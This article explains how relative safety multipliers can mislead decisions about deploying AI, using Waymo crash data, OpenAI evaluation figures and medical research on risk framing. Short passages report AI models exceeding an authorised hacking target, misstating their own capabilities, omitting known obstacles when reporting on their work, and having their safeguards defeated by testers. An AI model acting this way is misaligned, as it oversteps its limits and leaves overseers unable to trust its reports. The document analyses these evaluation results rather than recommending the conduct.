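# How relative safety multipliers can mislead decisions about deploying AI systems

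## What a safety multiplier is and who uses one

A safety multiplier measures how many times less often one system fails than another. If a new system has one fifth as many failures as an old one over the same amount of use, its safety multiplier is 5. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), companies that operate it and public bodies that test it publish these figures, either as multiples ("ten times fewer failures") or as percentages ("82% fewer injury crashes"). Medicine and road safety have used the same arithmetic for much longer, for instance to compare a drug with a placebo.

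OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such a claim when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement page, reports that in one evaluation the model was "three times less likely" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. A business that wants to hand its paperwork to Astra learns from this that the new model is better than the old one, but not how often Astra still misdescribes what it can do, so the business cannot tell whether a person should keep checking the work.

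A table further down the same page gives part of the answer. It lists a failure rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for Sol. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. A rate of 4.2%, or about one failure in 24, may be fine for a draft that somebody will read anyway, but it may be far too high for a system that reports, unsupervised, whether a payment went through.

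### Terms and conversions

To calculate a safety multiplier, someone has to decide what counts as a failure (the *event*) and how to measure the amount of use (the *exposure*), such as in miles, conversations or tasks. The number of events divided by the exposure is the *rate*. The multiplier compares this rate with that of a *baseline*, such as human drivers, an earlier model or a world without the system.

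Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes all of these, so its figures make a good worked example. The event is a crash in which anyone reports an injury. The exposure is 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, and the baseline, an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, was 3.77. Four figures follow from those two rates:

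- The *relative risk* is the new rate divided by the baseline rate: 0.67 / 3.77 = 0.18.
- The *safety multiplier* is the same fraction turned over: 3.77 / 0.67 = 5.6.
- The *percentage reduction* is 1 minus the relative risk: 82%.
- The *absolute risk reduction* is the baseline rate minus the new rate: 3.77 − 0.67 = 3.10 crashes per million miles.

The relative risk, the multiplier and the percentage reduction express the same information, so anyone who has one can calculate the other two. They can't calculate the absolute risk reduction from these, because dividing one crash rate by the other discards the rates themselves. The absolute risk reduction can also be converted into a number of crashes. Multiplying 3.10 injury crashes per million miles by 271.3 million miles gives 841, which is how many fewer injury crashes Waymo's cars had than the human benchmark, by Waymo's count.

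A percentage reduction, written as a fraction *p*, corresponds to a multiplier of 1/(1 − *p*). An 80% reduction is a multiplier of 5, 90% is 10, and 95% is 20. The multiplier rises faster as the reduction approaches 100%, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it. If the baseline system had 1,000 failures, that doubling removes 50 of them, whereas the first doubling, from a multiplier of 1 to 2, removes 500.

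A multiplier below 1 means that the new system fails more often than the baseline. A system with no recorded failures has no multiplier, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero. For example, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. For Astra, the useful figure to report is the number of attempts it made.

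The ratio leaves out the underlying rates, so it can give a different ranking from the absolute difference. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a multiplier of about 19, compared with 5.6 for crashes with any injury. But these severe crashes are rare among human drivers (0.21 per million miles), and the reduction is 55 crashes, compared with 841 for all injury crashes.

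The multiplier and the percentage-point gap can move in opposite directions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to track changes to the Astra announcement. Within hours of publishing the two models' hallucination rates, OpenAI changed them from 12.2% and 4.2% to 9.4% and 2%, and by the next evening it had changed them back. The first change raised Astra's multiplier from 2.9 to 4.7 but reduced the gap between the two models from 8.0 percentage points to 7.4.

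OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". That hardly matters for a score around 60%, but it matters a great deal for a failure rate of 4.2%, since a shift of 2.2 points was enough to cut Astra's rate by more than half. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release) does not give the number of test items for this benchmark. A rate of 4.2% could be 21 failures in 500 items or 210 in 5,000, and a multiplier based on only 21 failures is much less reliable.

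### Counting failures or counting successes

When a success rate rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the number of successes in 100,000 tasks goes from 99,900 to 99,990, a gain of 0.09%. The number of failures goes from 100 to 10, a tenfold improvement in safety. Both descriptions are correct, but the first makes the change look small, so a writer who wants to impress will pick the second.

When success is rare, a large relative increase in successes can mean only a small relative drop in failures. A filter that goes from stopping 1% of attacks to stopping 10% stops ten times as many, but the number it lets through falls only from 99 to 90 in every 100.

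OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the safeguards against misuse of Sol for hacking "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. The safety multiplier, however, depends on how much harmful activity gets through. Suppose the number of attempts stays the same and every one of them is harmful. If the old safeguards stopped 1% of attempts, ten times as many blocks cuts the share that gets through from 99% to 90%, a multiplier of 1.1. If they stopped 9%, the share falls from 91% to 10%, a multiplier of 9.1. If they stopped 9.9%, it falls from 90.1% to 1%, a multiplier of about 90. A tenfold rise in blocks is therefore compatible with almost any multiplier above 1. It could also bring no safety gain if the extra blocks all fall on harmless requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its more conservative approach can create friction for benign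 users.

The same system card includes a case where the ratio looks bad but the rates look harmless. Using a simulation on past ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, when Sol replaced GPT-5.5. That is a multiplier of about 0.7, or 20 more violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI called the relative increase notable, but judged that the absolute rate "remains low" and concluded that the model met its safety bar. Readers can judge for themselves whether the rate is acceptable, because the card prints the rates next to the percentage.

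### Who makes such claims

Developers make most safety multipliers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported the company's estimate that, after an update, replies to people in mental distress fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often, a multiplier of between 2.9 and 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for the launch of Astra, reported that the new model drew "roughly half as many flags" for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what its users and developers intend) in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

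Public bodies also use safety multipliers. In December 2025, a UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported a "roughly 40-fold" increase in the time that experts at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to defeat a model's safeguards, though they still found a way past every system they tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the figure compares two models released six months apart and covers biological misuse.

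To interpret any of these claims, a reader needs to know the event, the baseline and the *pool*, which is the set of tasks, prompts or places whose results are combined into one figure.

| Who and when | Claim | Event | Baseline | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, operator, data to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer serious-injury crashes | A crash with any reported injury; a crash with a serious injury or death | Estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas | 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas |
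| OpenAI, developer, October 2025 | 65–80% fewer inadequate replies | A reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines | The GPT-5 version of August 2025 | ChatGPT conversations about severe mental symptoms, self-harm or emotional reliance |
| OpenAI, developer, July 2026 | "Roughly ten times" more harmful activity blocked | A block by the safeguards | The safeguards of previous models | Potentially harmful cyber activity |
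| OpenAI, developer, September 2026 | "Three times less likely" to misstate its capabilities | An inaccurate statement about what the model can do | GPT-5.6 Sol | One internal evaluation |
| OpenAI, developer, September 2026 | "Roughly half as many flags" | A flag for more severe misaligned behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | A simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks |
| AISI, public body, December 2025 | 40 times longer to defeat safeguards | Discovery of a general way around the safeguards, timed in expert hours | A model released six months earlier | Requests for help with biological misuse |

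Waymo's row is the best documented of the six because it includes events from real use, a stated exposure and a rate for each side of the comparison. Two rows are not strictly safety multipliers. OpenAI's tenfold figure counts blocks, and AISI's counts hours of effort, which may or may not lead to fewer successful attacks.

OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations shows how much a multiplier depends on the last three columns, because the company measured the update in several ways. In actual ChatGPT traffic that touched on severe mental health symptoms, OpenAI estimated 65% fewer inadequate replies, a multiplier of 2.9. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, the share of compliant replies rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a multiplier of 9.1. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies,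 a multiplier of 1.6. All three multipliers are legitimate, but the largest is almost six times the smallest.

The choice of the pool of prompts makes multipliers vary even more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the share of acceptable replies before and after the update in 13 categories of hard test prompts. For emotional reliance, the share rose from 0.507 to 0.976, making failures about 20 times rarer. For extremism, it went from 0.933 to 0.925, a multiplier of 0.9, which is if anything slightly worse. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

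### The decisions that such claims feed

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and OpenAI's verdict on the 40% rise in sexual content was part of such a decision. An operator has to decide whether to expand a system that already works somewhere, for example by running taxis in new cities or giving an office assistant new kinds of task. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check on performance. It judges whether its cars are ready using a separate *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

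Customers decide how much human review to keep. OpenAI encourages them to keep less when it writes that with Astra "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence". The launch page reports a safety test for computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by itself. Sol failed in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%, a multiplier of 9.2. With AutoReview, an automatic check that can refuse an agent's actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, a multiplier of 2.4. A customer who already used AutoReview with Sol would gain 2.5 percentage points by switching to Astra, and should weigh any cut in human review against that gain rather than the 19.6-point difference without AutoReview.

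Such a claim also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relates from the system card that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A firm that relaxed its checks because GPT-6 Astra misstated its abilities a third as often would have to reassess that decision before moving to GPT-6.2.

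Regulators can use a safety multiplier when they grant a permit or decide which rules apply to a system. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Claims About AI* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify models by risk. They argue that decisions about regulation, funding and deployment rest on questionable readings of test results, and they propose that policymakers ask what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their brief deals mainly with claims about ability, such as "graduate-level reasoning", but they intend the questions for claims about risk as well. OpenAI's claim that Astra is three times less likely to misstate its capabilities is clear, but OpenAI gives little detail about what it tested. An outsider cannot tell whether the test supports the claim without knowing how many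 items the evaluation had and where they came from.

### An invented example: the office agent

Real claims seldom include all the numbers a reader would want, so here is an invented example that does. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, for 1,000,000 office tasks a month. Most are drafts of letters and reports, some are changes to customers' accounts, and a very few are actions that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting a record. The company replaces the agent with a new version, the mix of tasks stays the same, and the monthly failures change as follows.

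| Kind of task | Tasks a month | Failures, old version | Failures, new version | Safety multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 900,000 | 18,000 | 900 | 20 |
| Account changes | 99,000 | 990 | 495 | 2 |
| Irreversible actions | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| All tasks | 1,000,000 | 19,000 | 1,415 | 13.4 |

The failure rate fell from 1.90% to 0.14%, so the vendor can truthfully call the new version "13.4 times safer". It could equally say that failures are down by 92.6%. The absolute risk reduction is 1.76 percentage points, or 17,585 fewer failures over a month's exposure. The vendor could also report that the success rate rose from 98.1% to 99.86%, which means 1.8% more tasks done properly.

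For irreversible actions, the failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. If a manager who knows only the 13.4 figure stops approving these actions by hand because of it, they remove the check on the one kind of task at which the agent has got worse.

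## How people judge relative and absolute risk figures

A manager who sees only "13.4 times safer" may drop a check that they would keep if they saw the failure rates. Medical researchers have studied this kind of effect for more than thirty years. They describe one trial result in several correct ways and test whether the description changes people's decisions. They call the percentage reduction the *relative risk reduction*. It carries the same information as a safety multiplier, so the experiments bear directly on claims such as "82% fewer crashes".

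### One result, several descriptions

Fahey and colleagues (BMJ, 1995) surveyed people who spend public money, sending a postal questionnaire to members of 13 health authorities and similar bodies in the English region of Anglia and Oxford. The 182 members who took part scored their willingness to fund two programmes, breast screening by mammography and rehabilitation for heart patients. The questionnaire gave the evidence for each programme in four forms: the relative risk reduction, the absolute risk reduction, the proportion of patients who stayed free of the event, and the *number needed to treat*, which is the number of people who must be treated for one to benefit. Both programmes scored significantly higher when the members saw the relative risk reduction.

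The difference was larger for mammography, where the outcome is rarer. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, a 2007 review by Gigerenzer and colleagues, reports that mammography screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25%, from four to three per 1,000 women. The absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points, and the share of women who do not die of the disease rises from 99.6% to 99.7%. If the disease killed 400 women in every 1,000, the same 25% reduction would save 100 of them. So the rarer the event, the more effective a treatment looks when its benefit is given as a ratio rather than in the other formats. The failures that people worry about most in AI systems also tend to be rare.

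Doctors respond much as administrators do. In *Measured enthusiasm* (1992), Naylor, Chen and Strauss asked doctors at teaching hospitals in Toronto to rate treatments based on trial results. They gave lower ratings when they saw absolute reductions instead of relative ones, and the lowest when they saw the number needed to treat.

A later survey in Geneva compared doctors with patients. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), a news item for American internists, reports that the survey covered 1,431 doctors (a 56% response rate) and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients (65%). Respondents judged an invented trial in which 96% of patients survived on a new drug and 94% on an old one, so 4% died rather than 6%, a relative reduction of a third. The format biased doctors about as much as patients. Respondents judged the drug most accurately when they saw survival, mortality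 and the relative reduction together.

In *The framing effect of relative and absolute risk*, Malenka, Baron and Johansen (1993) asked patients to choose between two equally effective drugs for a serious disease, one with its benefit described in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. The drug with the relative figure was chosen by 56.8% of patients and the other by 14.7%, and 15.5% said they had no preference. Further questions suggested that patients favored the relative figure because they ignored the underlying risk of the disease and treated the disease as a certainty. Someone who reasons this way takes "cuts the risk by half" to mean that the drug saves 50 people in every 100.

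The review *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes an experiment in which the treatment choices of patients with high blood pressure varied even more with how the benefit was presented. Patients hardly ever refused treatment when they saw the relative risk reduction, but 23% refused when they saw the absolute reduction, 32% when they saw the number needed to treat, and 56% when they saw an estimate of their own chance of benefit.

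The largest of these experiments also measured what the participants cared about. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, recruited 2,978 adults online, mostly from North America and Norway. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor offered them statins, cholesterol-lowering pills that they would have to take every day and that would cost 50 dollars a month. They first rated how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay the money and to take the pills. The website then showed each participant one of six descriptions of the benefit, chosen at random. All six were derived from a 10-year risk of heart disease of 6% that statins reduce by 30%.

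| Format | The same benefit in that format | Chose statins | Liked this format best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | 30% lower risk | 74% | 30% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1.8 percentage points lower | 51% | 5% |
| Number needed to treat | 56 people treated for ten years to spare one | 55% | 10% |
| Event rates | 4.2% instead of 6% | 53% | 20% |
| Tablets needed to take | About 200,000 pills to spare one person | 55% | 3% |
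| Natural frequencies | 42 people in 1,000 instead of 60 | 52% | 31% |

The share of participants choosing statins was almost the same for all five absolute formats and about 20 percentage points higher for the relative one. That gap hardly depended on the participants' values. Carling and colleagues estimated that 66% of people at the lower quartile, who worried relatively little about heart disease compared with the cost and bother of the pills, would choose statins if they saw the relative figure. Among people at the upper quartile, who had much more reason to want the pills, 63% would choose them if they saw an absolute format. Format thus affected the decision about as much as a large difference in values did.

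### How strong the evidence is

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl and colleagues, 2011), a Cochrane review, combined 83 comparisons from 35 studies. It reports effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation of individual answers. Relative figures were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute one. People also perceived the risk reduction as larger by 0.41 when it was given in relative terms, though this estimate is much less certain (0.03 to 0.79).

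Understanding hardly differed between the two formats (0.02, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.43). Someone who can correctly explain a relative figure such as "five times fewer failures" may therefore still overrate the benefit.

Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate, partly because results varied between studies and partly because none of the comparisons measured behaviour. Participants only said what they would do about an imaginary illness, or how effective a drug seemed. The review also reports that none of the studies involved policy makers, which makes Fahey and colleagues' survey of health authority members valuable despite its modest size.

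The effect may also be smaller when people make real decisions. *Describing treatment effects to patients* (Moxey and colleagues, 2003) reviewed experiments on treatment, immunisation and health behaviour. People generally preferred treatments described in relative terms, but the effects of wording were less convincing in the better studies and in those that looked at actual decisions. In the study by Carling and colleagues, 63% of the volunteers had at least 17 years of education, and two thirds had little or no personal experience of the illness. The direction of the effect seems secure, but the 20-point gap isn't a reliable forecast of how many managers would change a decision.

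The experiments also don't establish that absolute figures lead to better choices. Carling and colleagues had expected the absolute risk reduction to tie people's decisions more closely to their values, but it did no better than the other absolute formats. Nobody can say whether 74% or 51% of these participants ought to take statins. The trial does show that a relative figure raises acceptance both among people who strongly want the treatment and among people who hardly want it.

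### The 1995 pill warning

A ratio can exaggerate a danger as easily as a benefit. On 19 October 1995, the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried twice the risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. Newspapers and television covered the warning heavily.

The absolute risks were small. About 3 in 20,000 women on the older pills would have such a clot in a year, compared with 6 in 20,000 on the newer, third-generation pills. The doubling therefore meant 3 extra cases per 20,000 women. Pregnancy carries a risk of about 12 in 20,000, so a woman who stopped taking a third-generation pill because of the warning and then became pregnant doubled her risk of a clot.

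*Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) estimated the effect of the warning by comparing conceptions just before and just after it. In the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by more than 7%, abortions by more than 9% and births by 6% to 7%. Most of the increase came from women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status.

Official statistics are consistent with this. According to The Independent, the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in October 1995 to 16 per 1,000 in June 1996. An Office for National Statistics study suggested that one in twenty women on the pill may have stopped taking it because of the warnings.

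The ratio was probably not the only cause. In *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, Mansour and Szarewski (1999) describe how the authorities issued the warning before the scientific papers appeared, and how many doctors received their official letter only after the media had reported the story. Women who rang a surgery that week may have reached a doctor who knew no more than they did. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the original studies, though other researchers disagree. But even if the risk really doubled, a woman could not use the warning to weigh her alternatives without knowing the rates for the older pill and for pregnancy.

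### Missing rates and mismatched framing

Medical authors have often reported a ratio without the underlying rates. Schwartz and colleagues (2006), in *Ratio measures in leading medical journals*, went through 222 articles whose abstracts gave a ratio such as a relative risk. In 68% of them, the abstract did not state the absolute risks behind the first ratio, and about half of those articles did not state them anywhere else either. (Guidelines for trial reports now recommend both kinds of figure.)

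News stories about medical research often leave out the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is to begin with. *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases* examined 170 releases and 496 resulting news stories, and found the base rate in 32% of the releases and 36% of the stories. If a release omits the base rate, a journalist would have to look for it in the original study, which may not include it either.

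A report can also mix the two formats. In *mismatched framing*, it gives a treatment's benefits as ratios and its harms as absolute rates, which makes the benefits look large and the harms small. *Improving the depiction of benefits and harms* (Sedrakyan and Shih, 2007) found mismatched framing in roughly a third of the articles it examined from three leading medical journals.

Evidence suggests that people accept a product more readily when they hear ratios for its benefits but not for its harms. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, interviewed 952 randomly selected adults in Michigan by telephone about a hypothetical drug for a bone disease. At first, 66.8% said they would recommend it to a female friend. Their willingness fell when they heard that the drug raised the risk of breast cancer, and it fell significantly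 further when they heard the added risk in relative terms. So a company that wants people to keep using a product has a reason to quote ratios only for its benefits.

The vendor of the invented office agent could do this using only accurate numbers. It might write in its brochure that the new version "cuts failures by 92.6%, while failures in irreversible actions rise by one percentage point". If the vendor used ratios for both changes, it would write that failures fall by 92.6% overall and double for irreversible actions. If it used counts for both, it would write that the company has 17,585 fewer failures a month overall and 10 more among irreversible actions.

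The counts still make the harm look tiny next to the benefit. But they are in the same unit, so the company can ask whether 10 more irreversible mistakes outweigh the other improvements. Cochrane similarly argues against reporting relative values alone because, unlike absolute values, they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

### Natural frequencies and number needed to treat

If ratios alone mislead, a writer has to choose a format for the absolute figures. One option is a *natural frequency*, which is a count of cases in a group, such as "42 people in 1,000", rather than a percentage. In Carling and colleagues' trial, 86% of the people who saw natural frequencies said they understood the information well, compared with 73% to 78% for the other formats.

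Natural frequencies help most with tests, where people have to combine several percentages. Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent's actions. One action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Many people would guess that a flagged action is probably harmful. With counts the answer is easier to see:

- Out of 10,000 actions, 10 are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of them.
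- The other 9,990 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 500 of them.
- That makes 509 flags, of which 9 are correct, or fewer than 2%.

Doctors find the medical version of this problem hard. An article from the Association for Psychological Science reports that doctors' estimates of the chance that a patient with a positive screening result for bowel cancer had the disease ranged from 1% to 99%. For AI, the problem matters whenever a multiplier is based on the number of flags, as OpenAI's "roughly half as many flags" is. If most flags are false alarms, as in this example, the number of flags can halve while the agent takes as many harmful actions as before.

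Researchers disagree about how far the advantage of natural frequencies extends. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) noted that two publications from that year seemed to contradict each other. The Cochrane review found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations, whereas an article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for the benefits and harms of treatment. The findings are compatible because the Cochrane result comes from studies of diagnostic and screening tests, where readers have to work out, for example, how many of the people who test positive have the disease. Comparing 6% with 4.2% requires no such step, so natural frequencies help less.

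The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction. In Cochrane's example, a drug lowers the share of people who break a hip within three years from 10% to 5%. The absolute reduction is 5 percentage points, so 20 people have to take the drug for three years to prevent one fracture. The same calculation works for AI systems. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid 3.10 injury crashes per million miles, or one for every 323,000 miles. Switching from Sol to Astra avoids one failure in every 40 computer-use test cases for a customer who already uses AutoReview, and one in every five for a customer who doesn't.

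People understand the number needed to treat poorly, even though it relates effort to result. In the Cochrane review, understanding was 0.73 standard deviations better with the relative risk reduction than with the number needed to treat, and 0.42 better with the absolute risk reduction. One likely difficulty is that the number gets smaller as the treatment gets better. It also hides the baseline, as a ratio does, because treating 20 people to prevent one fracture could mean a fall in risk from 10% to 5% or from 50% to 45%. For a general reader, showing the event rates with and without treatment side by side is safer.

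### When the absolute figure misleads

The dispute over COVID-19 vaccines shows that absolute reductions can mislead too. In the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, reported in 2020, 8 people caught symptomatic COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, with about 18,000 people in each. The vaccine reduced the risk from 0.88% to 0.04%, which is a relative reduction of 95% but an absolute reduction of only 0.84 percentage points.

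In *COVID-19 vaccine efficacy and effectiveness*, Olliaro, Torreele and Vaillant (2021) listed absolute risk reductions of 0.84 to 1.3 percentage points for five vaccines and argued that reports should include them. Opponents of vaccination then used such numbers to claim that the vaccines were "less than 1% effective".

The trial could never have produced a large absolute reduction. Half the participants had been in it for about two months or less after their second dose, and in that time only 0.88% of the placebo group fell ill. A perfect vaccine, with no cases at all, would have scored 0.88 points. The figure of 0.84 therefore reflects mainly how little COVID-19 the participants met in a short period. If 20% of unvaccinated people caught the disease over a longer period and the vaccine still prevented 95% of cases, the absolute reduction would be 19 points. (Whether a ratio stays the same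 in a new setting is a separate question, and later variants of the virus lowered this one.)

An absolute reduction is incomplete without the amount of use and the period it covers. Waymo's 3.10 fewer injury crashes per million miles is a reduction of 0.0016 percentage points for a five-mile trip, which sounds negligible. If 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles, the same rate means 3.1 fewer injury crashes.

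The unit in which a risk is stated affects how people react to it. In a 1978 experiment, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some participants that driving without a seat belt carries a 0.00001 chance of a disabling injury per trip, and told others that the chance is 0.33 over 50 years of driving. The two figures describe the same risk, but the 50-year figure made people more cautious. A vendor can make a failure rate look small by stating it per keystroke or per sentence, or make a small improvement look large by stating it per year across all customers.

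### From patients to readers of AI safety claims

None of these experiments tested claims about the safety of an AI system. The closest match is work on consumer products by Stone and colleagues (1994), who found that people took more care to avoid risk when they read that a safer product had half the risk of another than when they saw the two risks themselves. A company choosing between two AI models faces a similar choice. Applying the medical results to AI is an inference, and the effect there could be weaker or stronger.

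The effect of wording could be weaker for a company buying an AI agent, because the company can try the agent on its own work before deciding, whereas the participants in these experiments had only a description. Moxey and colleagues found that wording matters less in actual decisions, which gives this some support.

The patients in Malenka and colleagues' study went wrong because they overlooked the baseline, but a buyer of AI systems may not know it at all. Most adults know that heart disease is common and lightning strikes are rare, but few could say whether an office agent mishandles one customer account in 100 or one in 10,000. The wording of AI claims may also affect readers' judgments. The medical experiments mostly used percentage reductions, so they don't show whether "ten times fewer failures" impresses readers more than the equivalent "90% fewer".

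Researchers could easily run a direct test using the office agent's figures. They could show one group of managers the 13.4 multiplier, a second group the overall failure rates of 1.90% and 0.14%, and a third the full table by kind of task, then ask each manager whether to keep approving irreversible actions by hand. The second group's answers would be the most interesting, because its managers would have the absolute figures that medical researchers recommend but couldn't tell from them that failures in irreversible actions had doubled.

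## How the choice of baseline sets the multiplier

A reader who sees both failure rates can still draw the wrong conclusion, because one rate describes the system and the other describes a baseline that somebody chose. If a developer picks a baseline that fails twice as often, the multiplier doubles even though the system has not changed.

### One fleet in five cities

Waymo's figures for individual cities show how large this effect can be. In San Francisco, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 6.71 for human drivers, a multiplier of 10. In Los Angeles, the rates were 0.86 and 2.49, a multiplier of 2.9. Most of the gap between the multipliers comes from the human rates, which differ by a factor of 2.7, while Waymo's own rates differ by a factor of only 1.3. Against the Los Angeles benchmark, San Francisco's multiplier would be 3.7. Someone who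 saw only the published multipliers might wrongly conclude that the cars drive more than three times as well in San Francisco.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Multiplier | Multiplier against the Los Angeles benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
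| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Waymo's cars have their second-highest crash rate in Atlanta, yet Atlanta has the second-best multiplier. Phoenix has the second-lowest crash rate and the second-worst multiplier.

The last column isn't a fairer comparison than the one before it, because San Francisco's streets may be harder for any driver. If they are, a rate of 0.67 is a better performance there than it would be in Los Angeles. A San Francisco official who wants to know whether the cars make the city's streets safer should use San Francisco's benchmark, but it would be a mistake to expect the same multiplier elsewhere. In a city where people crash as rarely as they do in Phoenix, Waymo would need a rate below 0.2 to reach a multiplier of 10, and it hasn't come close to that in any of the five cities.

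### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Nobody records the human crash rate directly, so Waymo has to estimate it. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) sets out most of the method. All six researchers worked for Waymo, but they used public data: police reports of crashes in 2022 and government estimates of the miles people drove in each county.

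A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too, rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. In the United States in 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so the vehicle rate was 78% higher than the crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues found that several earlier studies had compared the human crash rate with the robotaxi vehicle rate, which made human drivers look safer than they were.

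The benchmark also covers only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, because Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways. People have fewer crashes per mile on freeways, so leaving them out raised the police-reported crash rate for passenger vehicles by 10% in the county around Phoenix and by 33% in San Francisco.

Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each one. The adjusted benchmark is the average of these rates, weighted by Waymo's mileage:

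adjusted benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's quiet district and 6 in its busy one. If they drive 80% of their miles in the quiet district, their average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive only 30% of their miles there, the human benchmark adjusted to that mix is 4.8. The adjustment raises the robotaxis' safety multiplier by 71%, which is appropriate because they drive mostly where crashes are more common.

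For injury crashes, Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment raised the benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. The effect changes as the service spreads. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the adjustment lowered the benchmark. It began to raise the benchmark once the cars moved into the busier north-east. Waymo (2025) reports in its data release notes that its benchmark for injury crashes in all cities combined rose from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles when it adopted the method in October 2024, which increased its multiplier by 29% without any change in its driving.

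### The correction for unreported crashes

The final step accounts for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so a comparison with raw police data would use a nearly complete count for Waymo and an incomplete one for other drivers.

The "32% correction" raises the human rate by about 47%, because if 32% of crashes are missing, the police have recorded 68%, and the count must be divided by 0.68. Scanlon and colleagues don't adjust fatal crashes, because they assume that the police record all of them, so the overall factor is about 1.46. Before the adjustment for location, the correction raises San Francisco's rate from 3.98 to 5.82 and Los Angeles's from 1.54 to 2.26.

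Dividing Waymo's multipliers by 1.46 gives an estimate of what they would be without the correction. The overall figure falls from 5.6 to 3.8, so "82% fewer" becomes 74% fewer. San Francisco's multiplier drops from 10 to about 7, and Los Angeles's from 2.9 to 2.0.

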